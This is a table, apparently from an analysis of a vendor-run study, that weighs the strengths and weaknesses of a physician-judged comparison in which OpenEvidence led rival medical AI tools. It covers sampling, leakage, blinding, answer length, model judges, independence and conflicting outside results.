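| Drawing the sample | Equal numbers per specialty; no count of exclusions at each step | Overall figure doesn't reflect the real mix of queries |
| Leakage | Company had already answered the original questions | Possible advantage; no evidence that it tuned on them |
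| Home advantage | Accuracy +24.7 on its own questions, +14.1 on HealthBench | Suggests an advantage, but the drop could be chance |
| Precision | 807 questions; intervals calculated by question and by physician | Chance can't explain the overall lead |
| Choice of judges | 1.2% of physicians contacted; 52.3% had accounts | Lead smaller among non-users (+22.6) but still clear |
| Expertise | Physicians matched to questions by specialty | Strengthens verdicts on accuracy |
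| Blinding | Names hidden, same display, random order; no guessing check | Users may have recognised the style |
| Instructions | Five separate questions, none on clarity | Favours a product built on citations |
| Ties | Five-point scale; results also given for "much better" alone | Accuracy lead falls to +9.6, so most preferences were mild |
| Length | Results split by which answer was longer | OpenEvidence led even when shorter (+17.2) |
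| Model judges | Three rivals judged the same pairs | Support the winner, but unreliable on the other ranks |
| Independence | Vendor supplied questions, ran the survey and paid physicians; outsiders planned and did the analysis | Main risk lies in collection; public data allow checks |
| Other evidence | NYU found the reverse; NOHARM favoured clinical tools on safety | The winner depends on the questions, the judges or the scoring |
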